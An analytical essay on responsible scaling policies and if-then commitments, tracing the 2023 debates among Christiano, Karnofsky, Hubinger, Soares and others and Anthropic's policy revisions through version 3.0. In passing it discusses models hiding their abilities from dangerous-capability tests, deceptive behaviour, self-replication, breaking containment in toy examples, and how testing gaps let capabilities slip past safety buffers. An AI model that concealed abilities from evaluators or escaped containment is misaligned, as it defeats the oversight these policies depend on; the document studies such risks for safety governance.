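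*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) came closest to describing the later policies. It reconstructs the case for OpenAI's strategy, though neither author fully accepted that case. In one step of the argument, an evaluation reveals dangerous capabilities, and the leading companies then coordinate and slow down before anyone releases a truly dangerous system. The post lists likely points of disagreement, including the chance of unavoidable jumps and whether a worrying test result would be enough to make companies coordinate. A commenter objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology.

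ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR, published its proposal for responsible scaling policies in September 2023. The proposal combined capability thresholds, tests to catch early warning signs, safeguards and a readiness to pause. It also called for developers to allow outside checks and avoid rushed or hidden changes to their policies. Christiano wrote a month later that he had recently been refining and advocating for the idea, and Karnofsky worked on it with METR.

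ARC Evals offered the proposal as a pragmatic middle ground between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry about catastrophe, without asking readers to accept a forecast of takeoff. Developers would measure what their models could do instead of arguing about how likely future dangers were. But a promise to catch early warning signs is useful only if there are some. One commenter on the proposal objected that it assumed AI would acquire dangerous abilities in a "logical order", as humans do. If AI acquired them in a different order, the warning signs might come after the danger.

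The early thresholds were deliberately low, for a reason given in the comments on Christiano's later post. One commenter had recommended testing for autonomous replication, roughly an AI's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help, because it seemed easier than almost anything catastrophic, including designing superhuman weapons or organising a coup. If the easier ability comes first, a test for it can give a warning even when nobody knows which catastrophe will follow. This is a more modest form of the premise of *Takeoff Speeds*, since the weaker ability has to arrive first and be visible but does not have to transform the economy.

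### Warning and response in Christiano's October 2023 post

Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023) that a very good policy, implemented effectively, could bring "perhaps a 10x reduction" in risk. He thought stronger signs of dangerous capabilities would probably appear before a catastrophe, and that realistic requirements could then lead developers to manage the danger or pause.

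He also thought there was a "well over 90%" chance that the first threshold in Anthropic's new policy was early enough to trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. This estimate covers only the order of events. Even if the threshold triggered first, Anthropic could have too little time to build safeguards, or could decide not to stop.

This confidence rested partly on how models would be tested. Another commenter, who had helped draft the policy, pointed out that a model would pass a task if it succeeded just 10 percent of the time, and that testers would first adapt the model to similar tasks and spend around $1,000 of computing power on each task. All three choices make it less likely that a model with a dangerous ability appears harmless. The same commenter invited critics to argue that testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute was too infrequent, and that models could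 pass the intended limit between tests. Even someone who had worked on the safeguards therefore considered a jump past the buffer a legitimate worry.

One commenter called the tenfold estimate "wild", arguing that even nearly perfect tests would probably lead to a pause of only a few years, which might not be enough to make AI safe. The commenter estimated that even a strong international treaty would reduce the risk of catastrophe only from about 60 percent to about 50 percent. This objection has little to do with takeoff speed, since a person can accept that warnings will arrive in time and still think that if-then commitments remove little of the risk.

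Christiano answered that good policies would require a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely difficult, and that he was imagining international regulation as well as voluntary promises. His tenfold figure reflected the chance of getting convincing evidence before a catastrophe, on the condition that implementation was very good. A simple formula shows how much work that condition does. Let *w* be the chance that a warning comes in time, and *f* the chance that people fail to act on it well enough to prevent the catastrophe. Then

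share of the original risk that remains = (1 − *w*) + *w* × *f*

If *w* is 90 percent and people always act well, 10 percent of the risk remains, which is the tenfold reduction. If they fail half the time, 55 percent remains, even though the warning is just as reliable. A pessimist who put *w* at 50 percent would expect half the risk to remain even with a perfect response. The failure rates here are invented, but they separate the two points in dispute, which are how reliable the warning is and how well people respond to it.

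Christiano worried mainly about *f*. He told the commenter that risks are extremely difficult to manage even once they appear, and that almost all of the risk comes from failing to manage them. He did not know whether governments could achieve a long pause even with good evidence, though he thought evidence and good safety standards would make one much more feasible. In the post he said that a tenfold reduction would leave a lot of risk, and that it would be reasonable to complain that a company causing a 1 percent risk of extinction was not "responsible". He added that a more pessimistic person might expect a risk above 10 percent even if every developer had a very good policy.

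### How much the policies owe to the debate

Some of the same people took part in both debates, but this is weak evidence by itself, because people in this small field read and commented on each other's work whether or not they agreed. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson thanks Karnofsky and Christiano for feedback, but he also thanks Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who were on the other side. Davidson presented his research at Anthropic in September 2023, the month the company issued its first policy, and suggested how companies could reduce the risks of AI speeding up AI progress.

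Better evidence comes from a premise that Christiano's takeoff argument shares with his case for the policies. In 2018 he argued that a weaker AI comes before a powerful one, and in 2023 he expected signs of dangerous capability before a catastrophe. Someone who accepted Yudkowsky's account of concealment would have little reason to think a threshold had more than a 90 percent chance of triggering in time. The policies therefore depend on a belief about how danger arrives, even though ARC Evals presented them as a way around arguments about how likely it is.

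The first responsible scaling policies did not take on an assumption of slow takeoff in the economic sense. Christiano eventually gave fast takeoff, by his own definition, a 40–50 percent chance, so he could not have been so sure of a timely warning if it had depended on slow growth. His confidence fits better with the less than 10 percent chance he gave to much more abrupt scenarios. He might well have expected a threshold to trigger in time during a steep but continuous takeoff, with developers having months rather than years to respond.

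Christiano also had a political reason to support responsible scaling policies. He wrote that in an ideal world the safest action would be to pause AI development at once, and that a lasting, enforced global pause that also covered hardware would reduce risk more than the policies could. But he considered such a pause very costly and difficult to achieve, both politically and practically, and thought the policies could get most of the benefit while appealing to people with a wider range of beliefs. He also thought a pause in the West alone might backfire, because hardware would keep accumulating for faster progress later and development might move to places with laxer rules.

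Even with this motive, Christiano's argument needed the gradualist premise. Political difficulty explains why he would accept a conditional pause when an immediate one was out of reach. But to think the conditional pause would remove most of the risk, he also had to believe that its condition would usually be met in time. Someone who expected no warning could still support the policies as a step towards regulation, which Christiano thought they would make easier, but would have to expect much less from the thresholds.

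He also did not assume that progress would stay smooth without intervention. He suggested that governments might limit how quickly developers increased the effective compute used to train leading models, to give society a "smoother ramp" and reduce the risk of surprises. Such a limit would help an if-then commitment by making large jumps between tests less likely. It would also apply before any model had crossed a capability threshold, so it goes beyond what most if-then commitments require.

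In an earlier reply to a critic of his forecasts, Christiano said he was predicting that AI performance would grow fairly continuously and predictably. He said he was not claiming that AI was safe, or even that the risk would emerge gradually. His forecast is therefore relevant mainly to whether AI capabilities could jump past a buffer between one test and the next, and much less to whether the tests would reveal the danger.

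## The 2023 dispute over scaling policies as a compromise

Much of the early criticism of responsible scaling policies came from people who were already very worried about AI. In October 2023, Anthropic was the only company with such a policy. The UK government was about to host an AI Safety Summit and had asked seven companies to describe how they kept AI safe in preparation for it. In posts and comment threads that autumn, people who agreed that AI might cause human extinction argued about whether the policies were a good compromise. Their dispute shows how much of an if-then commitment a pessimist can accept.

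### Whom the compromise was with

Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, called the policies a "robustly good compromise" with people who did not share his views. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if companies soon built sufficiently advanced AI using roughly their current approach. He also saw more than a 10 percent chance that AI would transform the world within a few years, too soon for adequate protection to be ready. He would have preferred a much stricter measure, an immediate worldwide pause in which governments halted general improvements to AI, research on the algorithms behind them, and the building of more chips for training large models. The pause might last decades, with a small step forward whenever one clearly carried negligible risk.

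Karnofsky feared that campaigning for this pause would produce a partial one instead. Some countries might stop while others carried on, or governments might ban large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving. When such a ban ended, progress could be much faster than if nobody had paused. He thought a moratorium on larger training runs would probably be good if Congress passed it with broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next administration was likely to reverse it. He had little confidence in either judgement.

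Karnofsky considered scaling policies more achievable because he thought three other groups should support them. The first found the risks far-fetched. The second expected companies to solve the safety problems in time, partly by studying more advanced models. The third thought the risks were real but perhaps small, and cared more about keeping the United States ahead. All three wanted less caution than Karnofsky did, and a commenter objected that it was strange to count only such people. The commenter joked that, by the same standard, global limits on computing power were a good compromise with everyone who disagreed, as long as "everyone" meant only people who were more pessimistic. Karnofsky confirmed that he had meant people who wanted less caution, and said that compromising with them was the most likely way to make progress.

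That is a reasonable political judgement, but it means accepting that the policies were never meant to satisfy everyone. Another commenter compared the situation to negotiating with a would-be killer over how many limbs to give up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10–25 percent, so the commenter did not see why compromising with his company was the right response. Karnofsky answered that being a compromise counts in a policy's favour but does not settle whether to adopt it.

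Whether anyone needed to compromise depended partly on public opinion. Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Karnofsky's post, cited surveys that suggested considerable support for a strictly enforced global pause. Ryan Greenblatt replied that people might support a pause on scaling, but probably not one that also stopped chip production for more than ten years and could effectively dismantle companies such as Nvidia.

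Some critics also thought the compromise misled people. Leahy and Gabe, who wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop, complained that many people in AI safety privately agreed with them but praised scaling policies much more loudly. As a result, people kept telling the two that they held a minority view. One reader replied that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. Karnofsky met that condition by publishing his views. Another commenter, Greg Colbourn, still wondered how far Karnofsky's financial interest in Anthropic explained why he favoured the policies over an immediate pause, given those views.

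### A pause with a condition attached

Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped to draft its policy, gave the most detailed defence in *RSPs are pauses done right*, writing as evhub (2023). He thought careful developers could already test reliably whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, but that nobody yet knew how to test whether it would try.

In Hubinger's plan, while models are weak, a company only has to show that they could not take over, so it does not need to know what they would try to do. Governments see the companies' policies working and turn them into law. Before models become capable of a takeover, researchers find a way to test whether a developer understands what is happening inside its model, and governments make that test compulsory. A company that fails cannot scale further, so it has to move resources from scaling into interpretability,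 the study of how models work internally. Hubinger offered this as one way things could go well, not as a prediction.

Hubinger also argued that companies might agree because the strictest conditions apply only to future models, and people give up future gains more readily than present ones. Sceptics can accept these conditions too, because they do not expect any model to reach the thresholds. He told people who wanted a pause to decide what should end it and campaign to have that condition written into the policies. He thought that even a permanent stop would most likely come from thresholds that were practically impossible to meet.

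Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, disagreed in a comment on Hubinger's post. The institute had called for a pause earlier that year because companies were racing to build larger systems without reasonable assurances of safety. Its call did not depend on AI systems reaching any particular capability. Aguirre wanted developers to show outside bodies that scaling was safe before they went ahead. He pointed out that a company that pauses until it believes its model is safe is under competitive pressure to reach that belief quickly.

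### Who has to prove what

Aguirre's demand was part of a wider complaint that the policies let companies continue scaling until somebody found a danger, when companies should have had to stop until they could show that there wasn't one. Nate Soares's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for reversing this default. Developers would promise not to scale further unless they really needed to, and would list in advance what would count as a need. Independent actuaries would estimate the risk each company was creating. In theory, the company would immediately pay the people it endangered a kind of insurance premium for that risk.

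Soares was glad that companies had begun to name conditions for pausing, and he ranked Anthropic's policy best among those submitted for the summit. He still gave every company an F, because he thought any technical progress towards AI smarter than humans carried an unacceptable risk.

One defender replied that the policies already put the burden of proof on the company. To continue scaling, Anthropic had to show through testing that its model lacked the dangerous abilities, which is an argument that the model is safe. The defender thought this argument was fairly strong for the models of 2023 but expected it to stop working once models became more capable.

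When a test gives a clear answer, it makes little difference who has the burden of proof. It matters when the answer is unclear:

| Test result | If someone must show danger | If the developer must show safety |
|---|---|---|
| The model clearly lacks the ability | Continue | Continue |
| The result is ambiguous | Continue | Stop |
| The model clearly has the ability | Stop until safeguards are ready | Stop until safeguards are ready |

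Anthropic later faced the middle case with biological weapons. It did neither of these things, and applied its safeguards as a precaution without stopping.

The defender's reply also has a weakness in the top row. The test evaluates the existing model, but the company wants permission to train the next one. A poor score suggests that the next model will be safe only if that model will be at most somewhat more capable. The burden-of-proof reply therefore relies on continuous progress, and the defender acknowledged that sudden gains in ability could undermine it.

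Supporters of a strict burden on developers compared it to the approval of new medicines in the United States, where a drug company has to run the studies and regulators do not send auditors to look for dangers. But there are accepted ways to show that a drug is safe enough to sell. In a later exchange, a sceptic pointed out that nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like for an AI system, so literally requiring one would amount to a complete ban. People who consider the risks far-fetched could hardly accept that as neutral.

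Another critic, who had been working on AI standards with risk experts from industries such as medical devices, thought other industries had already solved part of this problem. Companies in those industries normally start by deciding how likely and how severe an accident they will tolerate. They then search systematically for what could go wrong, estimate each risk, reduce it until it falls within the limit, keep monitoring it, and report the remaining risk to the people it affects. American nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor designs to keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

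The scaling policies had thresholds for abilities but no such limit on risk. Anthropic had called certain accidents "unlikely", and the critic objected that this could mean one in ten or one in a thousand. ARC Evals had suggested a threshold at which most people with a life sciences degree could use an AI to match specialists in developing a biological weapon. The critic asked whether it would be acceptable if only a tenth of them could, a question that can't be answered without a stated limit on the risk.

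This criticism is convincing about the thresholds, but the established methods were not ready to use either. The critic admitted that specialists considered the relevant international standards weak and that adapting them to AI would take a lot of work. Probability estimates are also much less reliable for an unprecedented catastrophe than for a reactor with decades of operating data. Such estimates would at least have forced companies to disclose how much risk they were accepting.

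A defender of the policies replied that everyone already agreed they were insufficient, and that the important question was whether adopting them would make better regulation easier to pass. The defender thought critics who said no must be expecting a takeoff so fast that governments would never get a chance to revise their first attempt. The defender expected governments to get many chances as AI's economic importance grew. Gradual progress was therefore part of the political case for the policies as well as the technical one.

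The risk-management critic doubted that rules would improve quickly enough, since aviation safety had taken decades and many crashes. Karnofsky answered that a single company can revise its policy much faster than an industry can revise its standards. He was right about the speed, as Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023. But in one of them it dropped its commitment to pause, so fast revision has not always made the commitments stronger. Other parts of the defenders' plan went better. METR hoped in 2023 that voluntary policies would be a testbed for regulation, and several American states have since passed laws that require safety frameworks. According to METR's later comparison, four more companies have joined the sixteen that made commitments at Seoul.

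### Dangers that nobody listed

Hubinger had praised the policies for taking effect only when a model has dangerous capabilities. One commenter corrected him, saying that they take effect when testers detect a capability and realise that it is dangerous. Testers can fail at either step. The risk-management critic cited Chernobyl, where engineers had not believed that the accident was possible, and argued that a company needs to search systematically for risks because its own list will leave some out.

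Hubinger was not very worried about gaps in the list because he expected most dangerous capabilities to be highly correlated, so a test for any one of them could stand in for the rest. Companies could check whether this was true and change course if it wasn't. If he was right, an incomplete list could still give a warning, unless an unforeseen danger required much less ability than the ones listed.

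Correlation does not help when testers fail to bring out what a model can do. David Krueger, an AI researcher, objected that new ways of getting more out of a model appear often and unpredictably. His example was chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. He added that a model connected to tools and other software may do much more than the model alone, so testers have to match the ingenuity of everyone who will later use it.

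Hubinger admitted that he had probably overstated his claim, but he still thought the problem was manageable. He argued that such techniques had generally added little compared with making models larger, and that chain of thought did not help much on most tasks. Testers could also look directly for the abilities that make the techniques work, such as noticing and correcting mistakes. If a model had these abilities, the company could limit it to users whose software it had checked.

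The first of these reasons has become less convincing. From late 2024, companies trained models to reason at length before answering, which produced large gains in mathematics and programming. Most of these gains came from new training, so a company that retested each new model could have seen them before release. Methods that users discover after release are harder to guard against. Hubinger's proposal to restrict who can use a model is expensive for a company whose business is selling access to it.

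To prepare for dangers that nobody can describe yet, another commenter suggested that a policy could state what a future test has to establish and forbid further scaling until certain outside experts agree that an adequate test exists. One example was to require approval from any two of three named researchers, one of whom was Krueger. This is close to Hubinger's idea of leaving an explicit gap for the tests that powerful models will need. He did not want to fill the gap in 2023 because companies could too easily game any test of understanding that existed then.

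With a default like this, a developer can keep an if-then commitment without a complete list of dangers. Not knowing what dangers a model poses becomes a reason to stop, at least above a certain level of ability. Someone must still recognise when a model has reached that level. The default is also more demanding than the bargain Karnofsky had offered sceptics, because they would face a halt when nobody had designed a test.

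Soares thought no list or test would be enough. The UK government had asked companies to identify and address emerging risks, which he took to mean that they would watch their models for problems and fix each one before proceeding. He expected careful observers to conclude eventually that the whole modern approach to AI could not safely produce superintelligence. In that case, the appropriate "then" in an if-then commitment would be to abandon the approach, which no company had promised to do.

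### Gains between tests

The defender who called test results a safety argument estimated that the overall risk was below 1 percent as long as Anthropic could make that argument about a model. The defender attributed most of this risk to rapid gains in capability, and less to models deliberately doing badly on tests or to a route to catastrophe that was easier than the tested tasks. The defender also doubted whether Anthropic tested often enough, and was less sure that the policy made continued scaling safe than that it made a particular model safe.

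This estimate was one person's judgement, with no calculation behind it. It is useful mainly because someone who thought the policies worked well identified fast or discontinuous progress as the most likely way for them to fail. The risk-management critic had asked some forecasters and safety researchers for estimates, and reported annual chances of extinction of several percent, up to 5 percent. The figures are not directly comparable, because the lower one applied to models that tests had placed below Anthropic's next threshold and the higher ones applied to models above it.

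Critics had noticed the same weakness. One commenter complained that Anthropic's policy, which sorts models into numbered safety levels, did not consider a model that skipped a level. Another critic worried that the whole plan assumed smooth scaling. If a model went straight past the safety buffer, this critic argued, the company would have learned that it could not predict its models' abilities, so testing more often and widening the buffer would not be enough. The critic said the company should then treat every later model as one level more dangerous than the tests indicated.

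Scheduling tests by compute also misses capability gains that come from other sources. In a passage that MIRI quoted, OpenAI said it did not use the term "responsible scaling policy" because capabilities could increase dramatically without a significant increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. Measures of effective compute try to count such improvements, but a developer must first know how much an algorithm helps.

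Karnofsky wrote that it was hard to rule out a catastrophic risk from a modest increase in scale, or from better ways of using existing models. He still supported the policies because he considered them better than having no conditions for a pause, and he expected regulation to go further. So a person could endorse the policies without holding the gradualist view, but would need something like it to believe the policies were enough.

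### Warning signs from 2020

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post from 2025, turns the format against the companies that use it. It imagines a commitment that somebody might have written in 2020, under which developers would pause if an AI did any of the following:

- behaved in a way that looked deceptive or misaligned, or pretended to share its developers' aims
- broke out of containment in a toy example
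- showed some ability to act as an agent, meaning that it could pursue a goal over several steps

The post argues that AI models have now done, or nearly done, all of these things, and that development has continued. It proposes that companies act as though they had made the commitment and pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them in place. Doubts about whether a model has really reached a milestone don't affect the argument, because the proposal is to pause when a system looks potentially dangerous.

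The obvious weakness is hindsight, because the list is from 2025 and its author could choose signs that had already appeared. A cautious person in 2020 might well have named deception, but many people would have rejected "some degree" of agency as too low a bar even then. Researchers may also have learned since 2020 that an early form of a behaviour is less dangerous than it once sounded. Changing a threshold for that reason is sensible. But a company under commercial pressure can give the same reason when it doesn't want to stop, which is why people write thresholds down beforehand.

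The episode is weak evidence that AI progress is discontinuous. Agency appeared in limited forms, containment failed in toy examples, and people had time to argue about whether each sign counted. This fits Christiano's view in 2023 that whether people would respond well to a warning was a bigger worry than whether one would come. If the post is right, its evidence is a reason to think people are more likely to fail to act on a warning, but not that a warning is less likely to come.

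It does not quite show weak resolve either, since no company had promised in 2020 to stop at these points. A commenter on *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggested the idea could help with the problem of the boiling frog, which supposedly stays in the pot because the water warms so slowly. Gradual progress can cause this problem. It gives people more warnings, but each new model is only slightly more worrying than the last one they accepted, so there is never an obvious moment to stop.

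In 2023, Soares asked what would happen if tests began to trigger, the leading companies announced they could not proceed safely, and smaller groups were close behind. He did not expect the problems to be easy to fix, and he wanted governments to have a plan for that situation before it arose.

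## Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. No other company has had an if-then commitment for as long, so the revisions are good evidence of which of the five conditions fails first in practice.

### Safety levels and the promise to pause

Anthropic based its AI safety levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for work with dangerous biological materials. Each level sets the safeguards required for a range of model abilities, and a model at a higher level also needs all the safeguards of the levels below.

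| Level | What a model at this level can do | Main safeguards in the 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously nothing catastrophic, like a chess program or a language model from 2018 | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be useful; Anthropic put its own Claude 2 here | Protection against opportunistic thieves, training to refuse harmful requests, tests for signs of ASL-3 |
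| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running | Security that criminal groups are unlikely to defeat, and no release until experts have tried hard to get dangerous help and failed |
| ASL-4 | Left open in 2023 | Left open in 2023 |

Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes. It excluded harm that AI causes indirectly through wider social change, so from the start the policy did not cover cumulative harm of the kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

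Anthropic left the upper levels undefined because it thought any definition written in 2023 would soon be out of date. It promised instead to stay one level ahead, defining ASL-4 and its tests before it trained an ASL-3 model. This plan works only if models reach the levels in order, with enough time between them to write the next definition. If a model went straight from ASL-2 to ASL-4, Anthropic would have no ASL-4 tests to run on it.

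The policy committed Anthropic to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever it could scale faster than it could meet the safety requirements. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. The policy allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state's reckless scaling made a global catastrophe imminent and AI could help prevent it.

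When a test gave a warning and the next level's security was already in place, training could continue. Otherwise Anthropic would stop training and investigate, with three possible outcomes:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before it resumed training.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay on hold until Anthropic had defined that level and built the security it required.
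- If the model was already past the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior executives would decide whether the danger justified deleting them.

The last outcome shows that Anthropic had considered a jump past the buffer. Its remedy still required somebody to notice the jump before the model did any harm or anyone stole it. Anthropic acknowledged that an ASL-4 model with unintended goals might hide its abilities from the tests, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, and that nobody could easily predict what many such models could do together.

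### A test at every fourfold step

AI models come in discrete sizes, and a serious test takes time, so a developer that means to stop short of a threshold can overshoot it. Anthropic tried to prevent this by testing often and setting its tests to trigger early. It would test a model each time effective compute had grown fourfold, even during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. The tests would trigger about sixfold below the level of real concern, so that training could safely continue while they ran.

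The time between tests then depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year,

months per fourfold step = 12 × log 4 ÷ log *g*

The table applies this formula to three rates of growth, and shows how far effective compute would grow between tests on a fixed calendar.

| Growth per year | Time to grow fourfold | Time to grow sixfold | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
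|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 7.2 months | 9.3 months | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 100× | 3.6 months | 4.7 months | 3.2× | 10× |
| 1,000× | 2.4 months | 3.1 months | 5.6× | 32× |

The first two rows are close to figures Anthropic has used. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates an ordinary year of progress with three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for ninefold growth. It illustrates a year at double that pace with 81-fold growth. The fourfold step would take 7.6 months in the ordinary year and 3.8 months in the faster one.

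Suppose a model falls just short of a test's threshold. It would become dangerous after a little more than sixfold growth, and the next test comes after fourfold growth, so only a factor of 1.5 remains when that test begins. If training continues during the test, that margin lasts about two months at tenfold yearly growth, one month at hundredfold and three weeks at thousandfold.

By the same figures, the largest unexpected gain the buffer can absorb is between 1.5 and 6 times, depending on when the tests fall. In this worst case, a gain of more than 1.5 times, on top of the planned fourfold growth, would carry the model past the danger level before the next test. In the best case, the planned growth only just brings the model to the trigger, and the unexpected gain would have to be more than sixfold. A gain of 1.5 times is small. A new training method that reached the same result with a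 third less computing power would provide it, if Anthropic's measurements failed to count the improvement.

In 2023 OpenAI objected to the word "scaling" on the grounds that capabilities can rise sharply without much more scale. A footnote in Anthropic's first policy defined scaling to include better algorithms as well as more computing power, so the two companies' written positions hardly differed. But OpenAI's point still applies in practice, because Anthropic proposed to estimate effective compute from measures such as how well a model predicts text. Such a measure averages over many abilities, so it can improve steadily while one dangerous ability improves suddenly.

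The calendar rule was a backup for catching gains that the compute measure missed. Smooth growth would have to exceed about 1,300-fold a year to cross the whole sixfold buffer between tests three months apart, but only 36-fold a year if the tests were six months apart.

### The first revisions

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic had found that the shorter interval led its teams to run tests often instead of improving them, and frequent testing does not help if the tests miss an ability. But at hundredfold yearly growth, effective compute grows tenfold in six months, which is more than the original buffer. Anthropic kept the fourfold rule, so the longer interval mattered mainly for gains that effective compute did not capture.

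Version 2.0 also removed the sixfold figure, which Anthropic could not measure with confidence. Anthropic instead asked its teams for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results. It also stopped relying on tests named in advance and required a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. This moved the burden of proof in the direction critics had asked for in 2023.

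In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that its latest tests had finished three days late. More seriously, some tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as chain of thought, which Krueger had warned about a year earlier. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had missed much, and began tracking such gaps.

Experience also led the company to relax some thresholds. In 2023, a model that could do half of a set of tasks related to copying itself would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. One sample task was to build a fake version of Anthropic's service to collect customers' access keys. Under version 2.0, success on such tasks led only to further tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that this level of ability did not justify ASL-3. In March 2025, the company dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one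 below, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. Both changes were sensible responses to new information, but the first removed an early warning and the second removed the only rule that had forced Anthropic to plan a level ahead.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. It narrowed the security standard so that Anthropic no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the weapons threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. Even if that is right, Anthropic was changing the standard just as it had to meet it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the central promise, describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could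 cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards.

### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. It lists two sets of measures for each capability threshold. Anthropic plans to carry out the first set regardless of what its competitors do. It thinks the whole industry would have to carry out the second set to keep the risk low, and it does not promise to do this alone.

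Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most from its own plans when it comes to AI that can automate research. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. Its own plan is to carry out ambitious research projects on security, keep central records of its AI development, test its models for bad behaviour and publish the results. These are useful, but a company can do all of them and still have weights that a foreign intelligence service could steal.

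Some promises to delay survive, but they depend on what other companies do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a model past the AI research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
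| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| It is in a close race with a careless competitor | No promise to delay |

Anthropic does not list the situation in the last row, which follows from the other rows. A halt would matter most in that situation, because safeguards would be weakest across the industry and there would be the least time to build them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

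The main addition is that Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company assesses the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each report. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve it too.

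Anthropic must get outside review only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the company has removed information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report, must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and publish their findings. Anthropic said it would try to arrange reviews before they were required.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals. Anthropic grades itself on them but does not treat them as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one success, an internal system for finding jailbreaks that was meant to match or beat the combined efforts of the outside testers in its reward programme. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027 and finished on 6 October 2026. It had chosen goals that it thought it could reach, whereas its old policy required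 whatever would make the risk low, whether or not anyone knew how to do it.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's main argument was that a developer that stopped alone would lose its ability to do safety research and leave the least careful developers to set the pace. According to version 3.0, this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely. Anthropic therefore dropped the promise because it expected competitors to ignore a pause, not because they had already done so.

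A second reason was that the thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than Anthropic expected. The company had hoped that when a model crossed one, the evidence would persuade other developers and governments to act. In biology, the result was ambiguous, so Anthropic had only a weak case to show them. Meanwhile, governments had shifted their focus towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress in US federal politics.

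Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its highest requirements alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance was easy, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose.

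Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and led the rewrite, explained his own reasons more fully. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to build protection against state attackers in that time without stopping development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost to a stop. He did not think Anthropic should do either on its own. The original policy had already warned that ASL-4 security would need new research and several years of planning. In terms of the timing condition, the safeguards would take longer to build than the available lead time, and only a halt could provide the extra time.

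Karnofsky also thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that models would cross early enough for developers to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to win support for global action. He now expected a company to believe its systems were dangerous well before it could convince anyone else. This undermines the compromise he had offered in 2023 and 2024, because evidence clear enough to persuade a sceptic would come too late for someone worried about AI risk. The two can agree on the wording of an if-then commitment, but they will disagree when someone has to decide whether a model has met the condition.

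### Broken promise or honest correction

Many people had taken the pause as a binding promise. One critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Others said that people had made career decisions because of the policy. The critic argued that a company has not really committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it would rather not comply.

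Karnofsky replied that he had never counted on a large voluntary pause and had always written about escape clauses. He had hoped that the policies would push companies to build safeguards and would later shape regulation. He regretted that the first policy had given such a strong impression of a unilateral promise, but said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

His account of his own views is fair, because his 2024 paper did discuss escape clauses. But the critics read Anthropic's 2023 text more accurately, which used the word "commit" and allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund point out that the second version widened that exception. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The unconditional promise therefore lasted about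 a year, and the conditional one that replaced it lasted another sixteen months.

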